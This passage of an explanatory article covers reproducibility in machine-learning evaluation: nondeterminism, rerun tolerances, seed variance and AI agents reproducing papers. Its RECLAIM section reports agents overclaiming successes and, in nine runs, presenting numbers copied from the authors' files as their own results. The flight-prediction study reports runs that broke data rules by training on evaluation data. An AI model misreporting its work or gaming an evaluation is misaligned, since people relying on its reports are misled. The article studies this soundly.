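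Higher precision also reduces variation between runs. Yuan and colleagues found that FP32 removes almost all of it, but takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, saves part of that memory by storing the weights of the model's linear layers in BF16 and converting them to FP32 one layer at a time for the multiplication. Every run starts from the same rounded weights, and the order of additions rarely matters in FP32, so runs can match even though the conversion doesn't restore the digits that BF16 dropped.

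LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, but it still runs its calculations in FP32, so it presumably keeps most of FP32's extra running time. With LayerCast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.3% on AIME'24 on each of six configurations of A100 GPUs, as it did in FP32. The standard deviation of its accuracy on MATH500 was 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.13 in FP32 and 1.14 in BF16. The outputs still did not match bit for bit, since up to 3.4% of the responses diverged somewhere.

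### What still differs between machines

Neither remedy makes two types of GPU produce exactly the same output. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports running the same small language model on a batch-invariant server with identical requests, first on an NVIDIA RTX 5090 and then on an RTX PRO 6000. The generated tokens differed in about 58% of calls in the two main sets of tests, even though the two GPUs share an architecture.

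The rerun covered nine of the study's 19 main tests for this model. The verdict was the same on both GPUs for all nine, and no configuration's accuracy changed by more than one percentage point. A checker who required identical text would have recorded thousands of mismatches that had no bearing on the claims. The rerun compared only one model on one pair of similar GPUs, so it doesn't show that conclusions generally hold when the hardware changes.

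Programs that run on ordinary processors can be rerun much more exactly. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) is a study of a program that simulates the human body. A co-author repeated all 1,280 simulations in 23 hours on a machine with an AMD processor instead of an Intel one, using a container with the exact software version. Every steady-state value was identical to the last bit, and only three statistics calculated from them differed, by about 10⁻¹⁴. For research of this kind, a checker can reasonably ask for an exact match on a different machine.

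### Choosing a tolerance

When a rerun cannot reproduce a number exactly, the checker has to decide before the rerun how large a difference still counts as a match. A tolerance that is too tight produces false alarms. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* tried thresholds of one millionth and found that they flagged harmless changes in the order of operations. It recommends basing the threshold on how much error the final task can tolerate.

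Reruns usually start with measuring the noise, or how much results vary between repeated runs. *Which reported inputs govern molecular docking reproducibility?* (2026) measured it for programs that estimate how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. Binding scores from repeated runs on one machine, with three seeds, typically differed by 0.04 kcal/mol. Scores from runs on other machines differed by 0.18 or 0.43 kcal/mol, depending on how similar the software was. The study set its tolerance at 2.0 kcal/mol, above both kinds of noise.

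A tolerance of 2.0 avoids false alarms, but it is more than four times the largest noise figure. If it is read as a binding energy, it corresponds to roughly a thirtyfold difference in binding strength at room temperature. A tolerance should also be smaller than the difference the claim depends on, or a match will have no bearing on the claim.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, derive a tolerance for each number separately. They write the result of a run as

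Y = μ + D + ε

where μ is the average result of the experiment as the paper specifies it, D is the shift caused by departing from that specification, and ε is random variation. Five people run the experiment independently, on separate servers. If they all follow the specification, D is zero, their mean x̄ estimates μ, and their standard deviation s measures the size of ε. A new result counts as a match if it lies within

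r = max(2.776 × s × √(1 + 1/5), 0.01 × |x̄|)

of the mean. The factor 2.776 comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the fact that five runs give only a rough idea of the spread. The square root combines the variation of the new run with the uncertainty in the mean of the first five. Together they make r about three standard deviations. If random variation is roughly bell-shaped, a faithful rerun should land inside this interval 95% of the time. The second term keeps the tolerance from falling below 1% of the mean.

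Suppose five careful reruns of method B solve 160, 163, 165, 167 and 170 of the 500 tasks. The mean is 165 and the standard deviation is 3.8, so the formula gives an r of 11.6 tasks, and any score from 154 to 176 counts as a match. Method A solved 155, so its score would count as a successful rerun of B. A match within this tolerance may show that the authors reported their run fairly, but it can't support the claim that B is better than A.

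Wang and colleagues applied their rule to 1,463 reported numbers from 36 papers accepted at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. About 70% fell within the tolerance. For another 12.5%, the experiments ran but gave incompatible results. The remaining 17% could not be compared because of missing files, faulty code, restricted access or too little computing power. A score well above the published one also counts as a mismatch.

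When a result is close to the tolerance, one rerun can pass and another fail. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) set a tolerance of 20% in advance and trained the same published model four times. The errors were 2% to 36% above the published figure. Both runs with one seed fell outside the tolerance. With the other seed, one run fell inside and one outside, and those two runs used different builds of PyTorch and of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for GPUs. The study did not establish whether the software or chance caused the difference.

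The code that applies a tolerance can also be wrong. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes such an error in its own analysis of how soon repeated measurements settle near their long-run average. The documentation defined the tolerance as a share of that average, but the program used a fixed amount. Of 98 cases, 80 settled under the documented rule and 50 under the programmed one.

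*Inference for Reasoning Models* requires exact equality only when a checker replays identical data through a deterministic program. Some findings are not single numbers. In one of the paper's experiments, changing the order of the examples in a prompt made accuracy vary over a range of 34 points. The finding to reproduce is that order matters a good deal for that prompt, and a range of 25 or 40 points would also confirm it. This kind of criterion is closer to the claim than a numerical tolerance, but it leaves more to the checker's judgement, so it is especially important to write it down before the rerun.

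### What a match rules out

An exact match is strong evidence that the released code and data produce the reported number. It rules out three kinds of fault, or makes them very unlikely.

- The authors misreported the figure. If B actually solved 156 tasks and somebody typed 165, the rerun gives 156.
- The release lacks a step. Perhaps the authors removed badly formatted answers before scoring and forgot to include the script that did it.
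- Somebody changed the results by hand without saying so, for example by opening the results file and marking five near-misses as solved.

All three depend on starting from the original inputs. If the release includes a finished results file and the last script only averages it, the checker gets 33% without running method B. Wang and colleagues therefore never accept a score file from the authors as a measurement. A separate AI agent traces each submitted value back to the program run that produced it.

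A match can't reveal a fault that the rerun repeats. Suppose the scoring program counts an empty answer as solved. In the notation above, the published result is μ + D + ε₁ and the rerun gives μ + D + ε₂, with the same D because the same faulty program ran both times. D cancels when we subtract one from the other, leaving a difference of ε₂ − ε₁. Fixing every source of randomness makes ε₁ and ε₂ equal, so the results match exactly however large D is. A flaw in the design of the experiment is part of μ, so it cancels too.

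A mismatch has more possible explanations than a match. Before suspecting the authors, a checker can run the program twice on one machine. If the two runs differ, some source of randomness has not been fixed. If they agree with each other but not with the paper, the cause is something constant, such as a different library version or GPU, a changed data file, or a wrong number in the paper. If the authors kept their intermediate results, the checker can then compare them with those from the rerun and look for the first step that differs.

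### Match and mismatch in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that before the rerun, the claim "B is better than A" has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, the rerun matches with probability 0.95, since even sound work sometimes fails to run as released. If it is false, the rerun matches with probability 0.90, because most false claims rest on numbers that the authors computed as described. After a match, the probability that the claim is true is

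0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 51%.

After a mismatch, it is

0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.025 / 0.075 ≈ 33%.

Among 1,000 such papers, half with true claims and half with false ones, 925 would match, and 450 of those would have false claims. Of the 75 mismatches, 50 would come from papers with false claims and 25 from papers with true ones. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to examine a claim more closely, but weak grounds for rejecting it outright.

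Two changes to the assumptions show what the result depends on.

| Illustrative case | Chance of a match if the claim is true | Chance of a match if it is false | Belief after a match | Belief after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most false claims rest on correctly computed numbers | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| False claims often come with wrong numbers | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% | 11% |
| As in the first case, but half of the reruns that would have matched fail because the GPU differs | 0.475 | 0.45 | 51% | 49% |

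The second row might apply to papers by AI agents that often attach numbers to the wrong run, where a rerun is well worth doing. In the third row, the checker requires a bitwise match on hardware that can't produce one, so a mismatch means almost nothing. Exactness is therefore useful mainly because it makes a mismatch informative, and it adds almost nothing to what a match shows.

Repeating the rerun doesn't help either. Once a deterministic program has matched on a given machine, it will match there again whether the claim is true or false, so ten matches leave the probability at 51%.

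### A trial with AI agents on 100 papers

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI agents can reproduce a paper's central result. They took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and set a target for each before any agent started. The target was the result of the experiment that needed the least computation while still supporting the paper's central claim. One paper, for example, reported 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images. Each agent also had a limit on GPU time, up to 96 hours on an NVIDIA H100.

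For 62 papers, the agent had to match a single value within the authors' stated tolerance or, if they gave none, within 5% of the value. For most of the others, it only had to beat a baseline or clear a threshold. The 5% rule doesn't account for an experiment's noise, and it depends on how the authors express their result. It allows a difference of 4.75 points for a classifier with 95% accuracy, but only 0.25 points if the paper reports the same result as a 5% error rate.

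The papers fell into three tiers according to what their authors had released. In the Run tier, the agent had code, data and trained weights. In the Retrain tier, it had no weights and had to train the model first. In the Reimplement tier, it had no code and had to implement the method from the paper's description. People checked that the necessary materials were available, but nobody reran the experiments by hand.

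Four agents each tried every paper once. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the runs from their logs and output files, and treated each agent's own report as unproven. Human graders scored the same runs without seeing the model's verdicts. The model agreed with them on which runs had succeeded with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

| Agent | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33 papers) | Reimplement (33 papers) | All 100 |
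|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) | 27 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) | 13 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) | 10 |

The best rates were 41%, 27% and 15%. Overall, 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. Each run cost an average of $12.21 for the agents' tokens and GPU time, or $66 per confirmed success.

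Unsuccessful attempts used on average 29% of their computing budget, so a shortage of computing time doesn't explain the failures. In 63 runs, the agent wrote all or part of the method itself and never checked any stage against the paper's figures. In one of these, the agent's own version of the paper's baseline scored 54.21%, compared with 61.4% in the paper. The agent continued anyway and reached 40.82% against a target of 65.9%. In another run, two incompatible library versions silently corrupted the training data, and the agent discovered this only after training a model on the data.

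In 76 runs, the agent followed a faithful procedure but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues could not separate agent error from variation due to seeds and hardware, because they had no human results from the same machines for comparison. These misses were more common in the Retrain tier (37 of 132 attempts) than in the Run tier (24 of 136). Randomness in training could partly explain the difference, but training also gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Five reference runs per paper, as in *ReproBridge*, would help distinguish agent error from random variation, but would take considerable human effort.

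Agents also reported matches that had not happened. They claimed success in 128 runs, but the grader confirmed success in only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and the grader confirmed 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, claiming 19 when the grader confirmed 27. In nine runs, the agent's main failure was to report a number it had found in the authors' files after its own result did not match. An editor who uses agents for reruns therefore needs evidence of the run itself.

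These rates don't show what the strongest agents could do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the leading closed models (Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini) because of their cost. Wang and colleagues tested three Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which matched 76.4% of the numbers on average when they worked from the original code. That trial was easier in one important way, because it included only the 1,029 numbers that human checkers had already matched.

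The same four models reached 92.6% when they received a package with repaired code, installation instructions, launch scripts and a guide to the authors' choices. All the numbers were known to be reproducible, so the original failures came from incomplete releases and the agents' mistakes. Until somebody finds out why an agent's rerun failed, the failure is much weaker evidence against a claim than the 33% in the Bayes calculation implies.

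### Is exact repetition worth the trouble?

Chris Drummond argued in 2009 that exact repetition has little scientific worth. He distinguished replicability, which avoids changes to the experiment, from reproducibility, which requires them. B's lead over A may depend on any detail of the first experiment, and repeating it with everything unchanged doesn't rule that out. If B still beats A with new code, other tasks and a different laboratory, its lead can't depend on those details.

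The Bayes calculation supports him on the value of a match, since a change of one percentage point is hardly worth a journal's attention. The counterargument is that reruns are a cheap way to find papers that need a closer look. In the illustrative population of 1,000 papers, they flag 75, two-thirds of which make false claims. At about $12 per paper for tokens and computing, that seems a good bargain. Investigating the failures adds to the cost, and if agents fail as often as they did in *RECLAIM*, most of that effort would go into finding faults in the checking.

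A second reply, which seems stronger to anyone who works with the code, is that exact reruns help researchers trace what caused a change in a score. Suppose a researcher changes one line of B and its score falls from 33% to 32%. If scores on that system vary by that much anyway, the researcher can't tell whether the edit caused the fall. On a deterministic system, the edit must have caused it, although the same edit might have raised the score with another seed. LMSYS recommends its slower mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Exact reruns also help with more demanding checks. A researcher who wants to know whether B's lead holds under a different scoring rule should first reproduce the original lead with the original rule. Otherwise, a changed result could come from the new rule or from a fault in the set-up.

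Drummond is right that an exact repeat doesn't test the claim, but it is still useful because it makes later tests easier to interpret and sometimes exposes an error for a few dollars.

Joshi and colleagues object that a single fixed answer hides the range of a model's outputs, and this applies to reruns as well. They report that a model that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts failed much more often when they reworded the prompts or sampled several answers. Rare but dangerous responses also tend to appear only after many samples, and an exact rerun will miss them because it repeats the same safe answer each time.

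When a model picks its tokens partly at random, SGLang's deterministic mode can derive the random part of each choice from a seed set for each request, so the same prompt and seed always give the same answer. A researcher can publish 100 seeds with the answer each one gave, and a checker can reproduce every answer exactly and see how much the answers vary.

Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs and reporting error bars when resources allow, and using FP32 when they allow only a single greedy run. Averaging also reduces the need for exact reruns, because average scores vary less between configurations. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the standard deviation of the AIME'24 score across six A100 configurations was 5.4 points with one greedy run in each, 1.7 points with the average of 16 sampled runs, and 0.4 points with the average of 64.

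## How much results vary with the random seed

B's lead of ten tasks over A could be due to chance if the scores vary widely with the random seed. A deterministic rerun can't measure this variation, so a researcher has to run both methods again with different seeds.

### What a seed fixes

The same seed always gives the same sequence of random-looking numbers, so every choice that depends on the sequence comes out the same.

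The seed can control more than the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Many programs crop or mirror the training images at random, or use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. The seed may also decide which examples go into the training set and which into the test set. When a trained language model writes text at a temperature above 0, the seed determines which of the likely tokens it picks.

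None of these choices is part of the proposed method. *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, by Bouthillier and colleagues, distinguishes a model, meaning an architecture with its usual way of choosing initial weights, from an instance, meaning one set of trained weights. Scientific claims are normally about the model, though companies deploy an instance. Fixing the seed reproduces the same instance if the hardware is deterministic. The score is then repeatable, but a conclusion drawn from it may hold only for that seed.

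### Rankings that change with the seed

The title of that 2019 paper uses "reproducible" in two senses, because a finding can fail to hold up even though anyone can repeat the computation behind it. To show this, Bouthillier and colleagues trained ten well-known image-classification networks on each of six datasets, ranging from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the much harder photographs of Tiny ImageNet. They repeated each combination with ten seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

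They did all this twice, because a comparison also depends on hyperparameters, which are settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. In one version, every network used settings published for a family called ResNets, which should have given that family an advantage. In the other, they searched for good settings for each network separately, with the same budget for each. Common practice is between the two. The whole study took as much computing as about 7,000 full training runs.

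The next step simulated a researcher who runs each network only once. For each dataset, a program picked one of the ten runs for each network at random, ranked the networks by accuracy, and repeated this 1,000 times. Separately, the paper shows trial-by-trial rankings of eight networks. On MNIST, the order changed so much between trials that other runs would very likely have contradicted a conclusion from any single trial. On CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 categories, the order was more stable.

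The difference makes sense, since good networks make so few errors on handwritten digits that they are almost tied, and a little luck can reorder them. But a researcher with one run per network can't tell whether another seed would change the ranking. A deterministic rerun wouldn't help, because it would reproduce each of those contradictory rankings.

Some findings held when the seed changed. The larger of two VGG networks beat the smaller one on every dataset, while larger ResNets did not beat smaller ones. So the experiment doesn't show that all comparisons from single runs are worthless. It covered only image classification, and it didn't measure how much results also vary with the choice of training and test data or with the randomness in the hyperparameter search.

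### Which choices matter most

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues also measured those two sources on five tasks: classifying images, outlining objects in photographs, two language tasks, and predicting how strongly fragments of protein bind to a molecule of the immune system. For each source of variation within training, they ran the program 200 times, changing the seed for that source each time and keeping the others fixed.

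They varied the data with the bootstrap, which draws a training set from the pool of examples with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. They then tested the model on examples left out of the training set. This imitates collecting a different dataset of the same kind.

The choice of data caused the most variation. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the examples. In 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of three common methods, chance in the search caused about as much variance on average as the initial weights. These contributions overlap, so they can't simply be added up.

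Much of the variation due to the data seems to come from the limited size of test sets. If a model has a true error rate τ and makes its errors independently, its measured accuracy on n test examples has a standard deviation of √(τ(1 − τ)/n). For a model with 90% accuracy and 1,000 test examples, that is 0.95 percentage points. This formula came close to the spread that Bouthillier and colleagues observed in their three classification tasks.

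They then compared the total variation with improvements other researchers had published on the same benchmarks. The two were of the same order of magnitude, and some of the published records did not clearly exceed the noise.

The usual remedy is to repeat the training a few times with new initial weights and report the average. This helps less than people might expect, because all those runs share the same data split and the same hyperparameters, and therefore the same luck from those sources. If σ² is the variance of a single run given whatever stays fixed, and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the variance of an average of k runs is

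σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ².

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρσ². In the 2021 experiments, an average over runs that differed only in their initial weights never became more precise than an average of about two runs in which everything varied. Randomizing every source except the hyperparameter search made the average much more precise, and on some tasks it matched the precision of as many as 100 fully independent runs. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when each run had its own hyperparameter search. Adding randomness to each run made the average more precise because the runs were less correlated.

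Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often researchers would reach the wrong verdict. If researchers ran each method once and accepted the new one when it led by about two standard deviations, roughly the size of the average published improvement, they would accept about 10% of methods that are no better and miss about 75% of those that are meaningfully better. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend running both methods repeatedly, each time under the same randomly chosen conditions, and calling the new one better if it wins at least three times out of four and chance can't explain the result. With 50 runs, this rule accepted about 5% of the methods that were no better and missed about 30% of those that were meaningfully better.

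### Choosing the best seed

A researcher can also try several seeds and report the best result. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) measured how much this could raise accuracy by training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, for 30 seconds each. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of only 0.23 points, but the best seed reached 90.83% and the worst 89.01%. The computer-vision community widely regards a gap of that size, 1.82 points, as significant.

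Longer training did not narrow the spread. On ImageNet, where Picard tested 50 seeds with each of three pretrained networks, the accuracy gap between the best and worst seeds was a little under half a percentage point. He notes that an improvement of half a point on ImageNet can be an argument for publication. Every run of a network started from the same pretrained weights, except in the last layer, so the gap would probably be larger if the networks were trained from scratch. But his networks were less accurate than the best of the time, and he expects some of the variation to shrink in better ones.

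Trying 10,000 seeds is unusual, but a much smaller search is enough to produce a lead like B's. If scores follow a bell curve, the best run's expected advantage over the average, measured in standard deviations, depends only on the number of runs. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical for AI agents on a 500-task benchmark.

| Seeds tried | Expected lead of the best over the average, in standard deviations | The same in points |
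|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

So if A and B were equally good, and the authors ran A once and kept the best of ten runs of B, they should expect B to lead by more than two points. The paper would state the winning seed, and a rerun would reproduce 33% exactly.

Researchers can select favorable seeds without intending to cheat. They change their own method many times during development, usually keep a change if the score rises, and rerun the baseline less often. Even a change that has no real effect produces a new random draw, which can raise the score by chance. Picard calls this an implicit scan of seeds. He suggests that peer review continues it, because major computer-vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year and reviewers prefer high scores. He suspects that many of the results in those papers are overstated,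 though he doesn't think the methods fail to work.

### Runs of AI agents

In the running example, A and B work through software or similar tasks one step at a time, so chance can affect the result at many more points than in a single prediction. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. They combined three open models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and feed it the results. They ran each combination ten times at the temperature the model's makers recommend and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 120 runs and 60,000 attempts at a task.

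The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% with the simpler scaffold, but its individual runs ranged from 28.8% (144 tasks solved) to 32.4% (162 tasks). The paper gives a rise from 31% to 33% as an example of an improvement that might be pure luck.

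Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the spread between runs compared with the recommended temperature, and for some combinations it increased the spread. It also lowered the average for DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced how two runs at temperature 0 diverged on a problem in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code and the other that it would "check" the source. The first then looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. In five attempts with the more elaborate scaffold, DeepSWE-preview would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so success on more than a third of the tasks would depend on chance.

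Averaging scores over 500 tasks removes some of this variation, but a team that uses an agent for a single job gets no averaging. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents working code that predicts which US flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They tested the resulting programs on a million flights that no agent had seen, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original code scored 0.7148.

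In the main experiment, three agents each worked with two models, and each of the six pairings ran 52 times. The averages of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095, less than the standard deviation of 0.0107 within a typical pairing. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared three-run averages for two pairings with the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of cases. It would take about 66 runs of each agent to distinguish the two with the largest gap on the same model.

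In the same study, the researchers retrained delivered programs from scratch, and the scores matched the recorded ones to within about 0.0002. Two fresh runs of the same agent on the same job differed by 0.0147 on average, roughly 70 times as much. Rerunning a program can therefore confirm its recorded score almost exactly without showing what the agent would deliver next time.

Picking the highest score was also risky, because the seven highest scores all came from runs that broke the task's rules about data. Ten of the 312 runs broke these rules, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation.

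### Retraining a language model

The agent experiments kept each model's weights fixed. If method B is a way of training models, randomness in training adds further variation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe an example in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They were training open models to reason in Greek, and accuracy wasn't improving. For several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

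The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or training recipe under study. The lowest-scoring run did much worse on logic questions (35.6, against 56.2 and 54.0 for the other two) and left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3%. This looks more like an occasional training failure than ordinary noise around an average. Three runs are too few to tell, and they give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation (4.4 points).

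In all three runs, however, the models nearly always wrote their reasoning in Greek, which the original models had never done in 1,000 attempts. Variation between seeds can undermine claims about small differences, but a change this large can be established without elaborate statistics.

Small differences are common in work on reasoning models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) lists results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and for six versions that various groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. On the 30 problems of AIME'24, the original scored 28.7 ± 4.8 points. Five of the six versions scored within that margin, between 24.4 and 31.3, and the sixth scored above it, at 34.7 ± 5.5. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the margins were much smaller, from ±0.1 to ±1.9 points.

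### How many runs the example needs

Suppose that A and B both vary with a standard deviation σ of 1.5 points per run, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found. With n runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

σ × √(2/n).

With one run each, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × 1.414 = 2.12 points, so B's lead of 2 points is 0.94 standard errors. If the methods were equally good, B would lead by at least that much about 17% of the time. This is close to the 18% from the coin-toss calculation, which assumed a similar amount of variation. If both methods have the same chance of success on any given task, a standard deviation of 1.5 points means that about 112 tasks should come out differently between two runs, compared with the 100 assumed in the coin-toss example.

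With one run each, B's lead would have to exceed 1.96 × 2.12 = 4.2 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. If B is truly 2 points better, that happens only about 15% of the time, and the reported improvement is then at least twice the real one.

The number of runs for a fair test follows from the size of the difference δ that the researchers want to be able to detect:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

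The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. For δ = 2, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 2.25/4 = 8.8, so the authors need nine runs of each method. For δ = 1, it gives 35.3, or 36 runs of each, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. The figures below come from the same formula with the lowest, median and highest spreads in the SWE-bench experiment.

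| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The formula treats σ as known. Researchers who estimate it from the same few runs need slightly more runs, and those whose runs occasionally collapse, like those of the Greek models, may need many more. Running both methods nine times takes 9,000 attempts at a task instead of the original 1,000, which partly explains why so many papers report a single run.

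With nine runs each, the standard error falls to 0.71 points. If B still leads by 2 points, its lead is 2.8 standard errors, so chance is no longer a good explanation.

### More runs don't add tasks

Those nine runs show that B is better on these 500 tasks, but the claim is that B is better in general. A thousand runs would measure very precisely how the two methods do on this sample, but wouldn't measure how they would do on a different one.

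The standard deviation of 1.5 points is enough to estimate how much this matters. Let p be the probability that a method solves a given task in one run. Some tasks have a p near 1, some near 0, and some in between. W is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks and measures the luck within each task. V is the variance of p between tasks and measures how much they differ in difficulty. If the outcomes of different tasks are independent, the variance of a score averaged over n runs, as a measure of the method's ability on all comparable tasks, is

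(V + W/n)/500.

Only the second part depends on the number of runs. For a single run, W/500 must equal 0.015², so W is 0.1125. For a method that solves 32% of tasks, V and W must add up to 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.218, so V is about 0.105. The choice of tasks therefore contributes a standard deviation of about 1.45 points, almost as much as the 1.5 points from run-to-run variation, and more reruns do not reduce it.

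In the example, A and B attempted the same 500 tasks, so an easy set raises both scores and this error mostly cancels out of the difference. If they had attempted different sets, the error would affect each score separately, and B might lead just because its set was easier. Testing both methods on the same tasks is called pairing, and it reduces the error in the difference to the extent that the same tasks are hard for both methods. The table assumes an illustrative correlation of 0.9 between their success probabilities across tasks.

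| Runs of each method | Standard error of the difference, different tasks | Standard error of the difference, same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.95 points | 2.22 points |
| 9 | 2.17 points | 0.96 points |
| 36 | 2.08 points | 0.74 points |
| Unlimited | 2.05 points | 0.65 points |

Without pairing, a 2-point lead never reaches one standard error. With pairing and nine runs, it reaches 2.1, just enough for significance. An 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point lead on comparable tasks in general would require about 50 runs of each method on these 500 tasks, or only eight runs on 1,000 tasks, which is less than a third as many attempts. A 1-point lead stays at 1.5 standard errors on 500 tasks no matter how many runs are added, so the 36 runs from the formula can establish it only for this benchmark.

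To benefit from pairing, the authors have to subtract A's success rate from B's on each task. The standard deviation of these 500 differences, divided by √500, is the standard error of B's lead. It accounts for both random variation between runs and the choice of tasks. Comparing the two average scores as if they came from separate experiments ignores the pairing.

Researchers who train models can pair their runs in a similar way. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend giving both methods the same data split and seeds in each pair of runs. Using the same split removes a large source of random variation that affects both methods. Using the same seed for initial weights may help little if the two networks have different architectures, but it does no harm.

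### Is seed variance an illusion of small test sets?

Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that much of this variation is less troubling than it looks. For standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, he finds that networks from repeated runs would have almost the same accuracy on the much larger population of images from which the test set came, even though their scores on the test set itself clearly differ.

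The argument depends on the finding that networks from repeated runs make approximately independent errors. Knowing that a network got one image wrong barely helps predict whether it will do unusually badly on the others. Each run gets a few borderline images right and a few wrong by chance, so its score varies by √(W/N) on N test images, with W defined as above. With enough images, the differences in score between runs would disappear.

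The figures from Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers fit this well. Pairs of their networks disagreed on 10.5% of the test images. If one network was right in every disagreement, W would be half of 0.105. With the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set, the scores should then have a standard deviation of at most 0.23 points. They observed 0.22, and Picard's 10,000 seeds gave 0.23.

Jordan proves that this variance follows from calibration. With two classes, calibration means that about 70% of the images that 70% of training runs label as cats are cats. A randomly chosen run is wrong on these images with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The runs split 70 to 30 on each image, so p(1 − p) is 0.21, half the error rate. The same holds for any other split, so W is half the error rate, and calibrated models that make errors must also vary from run to run on a finite test set.

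Where this holds, somebody who wants to use a network needn't worry about the seed, because a lucky one is no better on new images. But a paper that compares one run of A with one run of B on 500 tasks still has a problem, because luck affects both scores even if it comes from the small test set. Selecting seeds also becomes harder to justify. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, but if Jordan is right, the network that scored 90.83% should score about 90% on new images.

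The independence condition also seems reasonable for agents on SWE-bench, because the model has fixed weights and attempts each task separately. A benchmark with ten times as many similar tasks should reduce the spread between runs from 1.5 points to about 0.5.

The Greek models are a clear exception. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the error from sampling 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 if it is a 95% interval. Scores across the three seeds had a standard deviation of 4.4, and the lowest-scoring run lost about 20 points on logic alone. Its errors were clustered, so this model was probably worse in general. In the flight experiment, a test set of a million flights left a scoring error of about 0.0005, but the agents' results varied by twenty times as much, so the runs had produced programs of different quality.

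A second test set can show whether seeds differ only by luck. If they do, the run that scored highest on the first set should be ordinary on the second. In the flight experiment, runs ranked almost identically on the evaluation data and on the million unseen flights, with a correlation of 0.99. Keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules therefore gave a program that was actually better, by 0.0081 at the median. A team that wants one good program can reasonably select this way, but the winner's score doesn't measure how well the agent usually does.

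## Errors that survive every rerun and every seed

Suppose the researchers who compared A and B now run each method with 40 seeds on the same 500 tasks. B averages 33% and A averages 31%. If single runs vary by 1.5 points, as before, the standard error of the difference is 0.34 points. B's lead is then about six standard errors, which is too large to attribute to lucky seeds. The researchers release everything, and all 80 runs reproduce exactly.

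"B is better than A" can be false even if B scores higher in every rerun and with every seed. Anything that adds 2 points to B's score in every run, or takes 2 points from A's, also adds 2 points to B's average lead over A.

### Answers that leak into the training data

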